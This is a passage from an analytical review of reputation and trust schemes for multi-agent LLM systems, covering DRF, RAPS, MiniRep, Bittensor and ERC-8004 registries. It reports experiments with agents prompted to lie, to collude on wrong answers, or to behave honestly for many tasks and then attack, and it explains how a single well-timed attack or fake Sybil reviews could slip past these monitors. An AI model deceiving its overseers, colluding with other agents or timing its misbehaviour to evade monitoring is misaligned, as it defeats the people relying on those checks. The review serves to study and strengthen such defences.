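After 90 selections, an agent that has worked five times gets a bonus of 1.34, and one that has worked ten times gets 0.95. With the paper's weighting for programming tasks, that gap outweighs a 0.5 lead in reputation. The bonus helps an operator find good newcomers quickly. A dishonest owner can also benefit by opening a new account, because it starts with a middling reputation and is selected first.

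Selecting agents partly on cost could also favour careless ones. The published formula adds an agent's cost to its selection score, which would favour expensive agents, but the stated aim is to favour cheap ones, and the reported costs are lower than those of rival systems. If the system does prefer low bids, the careless agents in the earlier example, which skipped backups to finish sooner, could underbid the careful ones. When a careless agent with a reputation of 0.95 has a failure that its peers rate at 0.5, its reputation drops to 0.90 and takes about seven good results to recover. With recovery that quick and disasters rare, the careless agent would get most of the work.

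Lou and colleagues report that DRF performed well against other frameworks. With 18 agents to choose from, DRF solved 92.9 per cent of a set of programming tasks. DyLAN, an older system in which agents also rate each other but weak ones can return for later tasks, solved 88.3 per cent. On logic puzzles, DRF solved 70.5 per cent and DyLAN 66.2 per cent.

All the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 and differed in ability only because of their prompts. Weak agents were told to give simple, mostly incorrect answers. Within 30 tasks, the strong and weak agents had clearly different reputations, so the scheme can separate agents whose quality is stable and very unequal. None of the agents tried to deceive their raters or saved their bad work for an important task.

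### How quickly trust is lost

An operator can make results count for less as they age, so that a good record protects an agent for less time. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system named RAPS. Agents send messages to whichever peers have declared an interest in the subject, and a reputation layer lets each agent avoid peers it distrusts. There is no central score. Each agent has a "watchdog", a language model that marks every message the agent gets back as acceptable or not.

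The watchdog keeps two counts for each peer, one bad and one good, and both start at 1. Each new message multiplies both counts by 0.9 and then adds 1 to one of them. The estimated chance that the peer will misbehave is

bad count/(bad count + good count),

and the agent stops sending work to a peer when this reaches 0.7. Apart from the fading, this is the Beta rule.

If an agent relies only on its own observations, a newcomer reaches 0.68 after one bad message and 0.77 after two, so two bad messages at the start are enough to exclude it. The agent then sends it no more work, so the newcomer cannot recover, even if the bad messages were bad luck. A veteran with a long clean record would need 12 bad messages in a row to be excluded. An agent that alternated good and bad messages would never get above 0.53, so it would never be excluded despite misbehaving half the time.

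Agents also exchange opinions about their peers. An agent accepts a report if it is close to what the agent already believes, or if the agent trusts the witness. A report that differs too much from the agent's belief lowers the witness's standing. This makes it harder to spread lies about a good agent, but it can also penalize a witness who truthfully warns that a well-regarded agent has started to misbehave.

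Li and colleagues prompted some agents to lie, then tested teams on 153 general-knowledge questions. The reputation layer had a large measured effect.

| Team | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 truthful | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 truthful, 1 lying | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 3 truthful, 2 lying | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 truthful, 3 lying | 33.3% | 83.0% |

With no liars in the team, reputation added only 1.3 points, or two questions. With three liars it added 50.

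Most of the benefit probably comes from having a capable model check each message as it arrives, rather than from the reputation records. The published algorithm resets every reputation at the start of a question, and each question lasts at most five rounds, so an agent sees only a few messages from any peer. Li and colleagues list carrying reputations between sessions as future work. The liars also lied constantly from the first message, so the test included no agents that had built up a good record and could exploit the 12 failures it would allow.

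### Weights from history under attack

Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep against seven attacks, which fall into three groups. In the first, malicious agents agree on a wrong answer within a single task, sometimes giving different arguments for it so that they look independent. In the second, they answer honestly for the first 30 tasks and then attack, either all together or in a changing selection. Attacks in the third group make one small change to a good answer, such as a different arithmetic operation or a shifted boundary value.

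Each team had ten agents, three of them malicious, and worked through the same 100 tasks in each subject. After every task, a small language model trained to recognise wrong answers rated each agent, and all the reputation methods used these ratings. Under these methods, after a warm-up, only the seven agents with the highest weights could vote on the next task.

The methods differ in how they turn ratings into weights. The Beta method keeps every rating forever. A moving average gives the old score a weight of 85 per cent and the latest rating 15 per cent. EigenTrust, as adapted for this test, subtracts bad evidence from good. TrueSkill, which comes from online gaming, ranks the agents on each task and estimates both their skill and how uncertain that estimate is. Babylon, an open-source project, combines several measures and gives up to a fifth of the total score for activity, which an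 agent earns in full after fifty tasks, however badly it did them.

The table gives average accuracy over four mixtures of strong and weak models. The attacked columns also average over all seven attacks and four choices of which agents were malicious.

| Method | Mathematics, no attack | Mathematics, attacked | Programming, no attack | Programming, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, all ten | 59.3% | 43.8% | 79.5% | 51.8% |
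| Equal votes, random seven | 56.3% | 43.5% | 78.8% | 56.1% |
| Beta | 55.3% | 54.4% | 76.8% | 73.9% |
| Moving average | 54.8% | 53.9% | 77.5% | 74.7% |
| Babylon | 54.3% | 52.5% | 77.0% | 72.2% |
| TrueSkill | 51.8% | 48.6% | 77.5% | 71.0% |
| EigenTrust | 56.0% | 42.0% | 76.5% | 77.9% |
| MiniRep | 66.8% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 78.2% |

When nobody attacked, choosing seven agents by their history was no better than choosing seven at random, in either subject. The models differed a lot in ability, so this counts against using a track record to find the most accurate agents. History did help in a third subject, labelling the emotions in short texts, where the Beta method was exactly right on 21.5 per cent of texts, against 17.5 per cent for a random seven. Each setting had a single run, so the differences of a point or two in the table could be chance.

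History was very useful under attack. On mathematics, the Beta method scored 4 points lower than equal votes when there were no attacks and about 10.6 points higher when there were, so it is worth using if attacks occur more than about 27 per cent of the time. For programming, the break-even rate is about 11 per cent. The experiment somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the system kept exactly seven agents, the same as the number of honest ones.

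EigenTrust was the exception, because on mathematics it let at least one malicious answer into the vote on 95 per cent of attacked tasks, the same rate as picking seven agents at random. It gives an agent credit only if the good evidence about that agent exceeds the bad, and it returns to equal weights if no agent qualifies. The rating model marked 45 per cent of ordinary mathematics answers as poor but only 6 per cent of ordinary programs, which probably explains why EigenTrust failed on mathematics and worked well on programming.

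Reputation methods differed in how well they resisted agents that built a reputation before attacking. In one programming test with highly ranked models as the attackers, equal voting fell from 83 to 45 per cent and TrueSkill from 77 to 51. The Beta method fell only from 79 to 75, and the moving average from 79 to 77.

Those small losses don't show how much harm a single attack could do. After 30 perfect ratings, an agent has a Beta score of 0.97, which falls below 0.7 only after 13 ratings of zero. The moving average falls below 0.7 after three. Both methods had time to react because the attackers kept attacking on all 70 remaining tasks. An attacker that struck only once, on the most important task, would still have its full reputation, and the damage would appear in these figures as one wrong answer in 100.

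MiniRep tries to stop that first attack by judging the current answer before the vote. It multiplies an agent's weight from past tasks by

exp(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk),

where quality describes the answer just given, and risk combines warning signs in that answer with the agent's record of suspicious behaviour. A blocked answer has a risk of at least 0.9, which cuts the agent's weight to less than a thousandth even before a further penalty. Its memory is also deliberately lopsided. The record of recent quality moves 30 per cent of the way towards a worse result but only 8 per cent of the way towards a better one. Finally, MiniRep limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model. Three equally weighted copies together count for 1.11 times as much as one.

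On mathematics, MiniRep beat every other method in 84 of the 112 attack conditions, but it had no advantage when all the models were weak, scoring 35.7 per cent to Beta's 36.0. Its gains came mainly from recognising bad answers rather than from detecting attacks, since its attack detector flagged only about 35 per cent of malicious answers on mathematics and 10 per cent on programming.

Part of the quality score measures how well an answer agrees with the others, so an agent loses weight if it is the only one to notice a danger, as also happens under WOMAC. Using MiniRep also requires knowing which agents share a model and that each will keep its identity. A company that runs its own agents has this information, but it is usually unavailable in an open network.

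### Stake as influence

Open networks often use stake to make identities expensive. Bittensor is the largest such network for AI. Holders of its token, TAO, can trade or stake it. The network is divided into subnets, which are separate markets for particular services such as answering prompts or storing files. In each subnet, "miners" do the work and "validators" score it. Other TAO holders can stake their tokens on a validator for a share of its earnings.

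Every 360 blocks, the network combines the validators' scores using Yuma Consensus. It finds the stake-weighted median score for each miner, lowers any higher score to that median, and pays miners in proportion to the stake-weighted average of the resulting scores. Validators earn more when their own scores are close to the consensus. Miners receive 41 per cent of new tokens, validators 41 per cent and the subnets' creators 18 per cent.

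Suppose three validators hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the stake and score a miner at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The weighted median is 0.8, so the network cuts the 0.9 to 0.8 and the miner's result is 0.56. If the validators instead held 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the median would be 0.2. The network would cut the other two scores to 0.2, so the largest holder alone would decide the result.

The cut protects miners' pay from a minority that inflates scores for its friends, but not from a majority. It also rewards validators for predicting the majority, so a validator can earn well by copying the largest holders' scores without looking at the miners' work.

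Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how this worked in practice, using 6.7 million daily records of 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. Both work for FLock.io, which develops its own decentralised AI platform. Bittensor changed how it values subnets the day after the data end, so the figures describe the older system.

In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake, and the top 1 per cent by earnings took 24 per cent of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets held most of the stake. Concentration was lower in older subnets and in those with more wallets.

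Much of the gap between 90 per cent of stake and 24 per cent of rewards probably comes from mixing two roles, since validators need stake for influence and miners are paid for work. Among validators alone, stake and rewards were similarly concentrated, with the top 1 per cent holding a median 66 per cent of the stake and taking 69 per cent of the rewards.

Lui and Sun then asked whether rewards follow stake or performance. The table gives their typical correlations within subnets.

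| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |

Performance accounts for 1 to 9 per cent of the variation in miners' rewards, and stake accounts for 25 to 64 per cent. Lui and Sun conclude that stake drives rewards and that the network pays too little for quality.

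The case that stake drives earnings is strong for validators, because the rules give stake a direct role in what they earn. It is weaker for miners, because miners that leave their earnings in their wallets as stake would produce the same correlation between stake and earnings. The performance scores also don't use an independent standard of quality. A miner's score reflects how far validators agree about its work, and a validator's score reflects how closely it matches the stake-weighted median.

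When rewards are proportional to stake and stakeholders reinvest them, every share stays the same, as it does when new credit is issued in proportion to existing balances. The network then doesn't select for accuracy or anything else. A validator that scores carelessly does earn less, so its share slowly falls, but its owner can make up the difference by buying more TAO. An agent with bad beliefs in a betting market could also bring in new money, but it would keep losing that money to the other agents.

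Lui and Sun propose, among other remedies, capping the stake that counts for any wallet at the 88th percentile. On past data, this increases the number of wallets that would have to collude to control a subnet. But those data come from a time without a cap, when owners had no reason to evade one. Under a cap, a large holder could keep its influence by dividing its stake among many wallets, so the cap would work only if the network could tell which wallets have the same owner.

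### Open registries

ERC-8004 is a draft standard from 2025 for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single party controls. An owner creates an identity for an agent in one registry, without putting up a stake. Clients post feedback about the agent in another registry, where anyone can read it. The standard is meant to let agents from different companies find and assess each other without a central marketplace.

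The standard specifies how to record feedback but not how to turn it into a weight. A marketplace could average the ratings, count them or ignore all but a few reviewers. Whichever method it uses, the reliability of the ratings depends on the people or programs that posted them.

Zhang and colleagues note that feedback in deployed registries rarely comes from verifiable interactions. Their sources include *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, an empirical study of ERC-8004 by Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026). Unverified feedback leaves a registry open to Sybil identities, which are accounts that one party runs while pretending to be many separate parties.

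Fake reviews could inflate an agent's score. Suppose an agent has ten genuine ratings, five good and five bad, so its Beta score is 0.50. If its owner added ten fake good ratings, the score would rise to 0.73. With 90 instead of ten, it would rise to 0.94. If new accounts cost little, an owner can create more of them to raise the score further.

In the model by Gatta and colleagues, the main defence against agents that use a good reputation to steal is the slow start they face under a new name. If an owner can easily fake a long record full of praise, this defence also disappears, and stealing repeatedly becomes the better plan for even the largest agents.

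Accepting reviews only from accounts that have paid the agent would raise the cost of a fake review only slightly, because an owner who pays their own agent gets the money back, minus the transaction fee. A client could instead count only reviews from reviewers it already knows. That works well for a large company with many partners but does little for a newcomer, who needs the registry most.

### The schemes compared

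The theorems showing that wealth follows accuracy assume a known outcome, an update that multiplies each agent's wealth by the ratio of its belief to the price, and a fixed set of agents. None of these schemes meets all three conditions. They also lack the complete market and planned saving that would make agents' attitudes to risk irrelevant.

Columns two to four of the table describe the published rules and test conditions. In the last column, "measured" marks claims that experiments or network data support directly, and "inferred" marks claims that follow from the rules.

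| Scheme | What replaces a known outcome | How gains and losses compare | Can an agent start again? | What it most likely selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility scoring | A judge model's verdict | Nearly equal, and larger for influential agents | Not tested | Accuracy, with a good judge (measured); manipulation, with a weak one (inferred) |
| Dynamic Reputation Filtering | Ratings by other agents | Depends on current reputation; very bad work may cost nothing | Yes, and new accounts get priority | Accuracy, if abilities are stable (measured); risk-taking, if careless agents bid less (inferred) |
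| RAPS | A watchdog model's verdict | Equal counts that fade | Yes, reputations reset with each question | Accuracy, against constant liars (measured); luck, in the first few messages (inferred) |
| Beta weights in MiniRep's tests | A small model's rating | Equal counts that never fade | No, by assumption | Accuracy, under sustained attack (measured); manipulation, by an agent that strikes once (inferred) |
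| MiniRep | A small model's rating and agreement with others | Recent losses count more | No, by assumption | Accuracy on mathematics, in most mixtures of models (measured); agreement with the majority (inferred) |
| Bittensor, to February 2025 | Stake-weighted scores by validators | Poor scoring reduces earnings; owners can add stake | Yes, but stake is costly | Capital, among validators (measured); capital, among miners (inferred) |
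| ERC-8004 registries | Reviews that anyone can post | Depends on who reads the reviews | Yes, by registering a new identity | Manipulation (inferred) |
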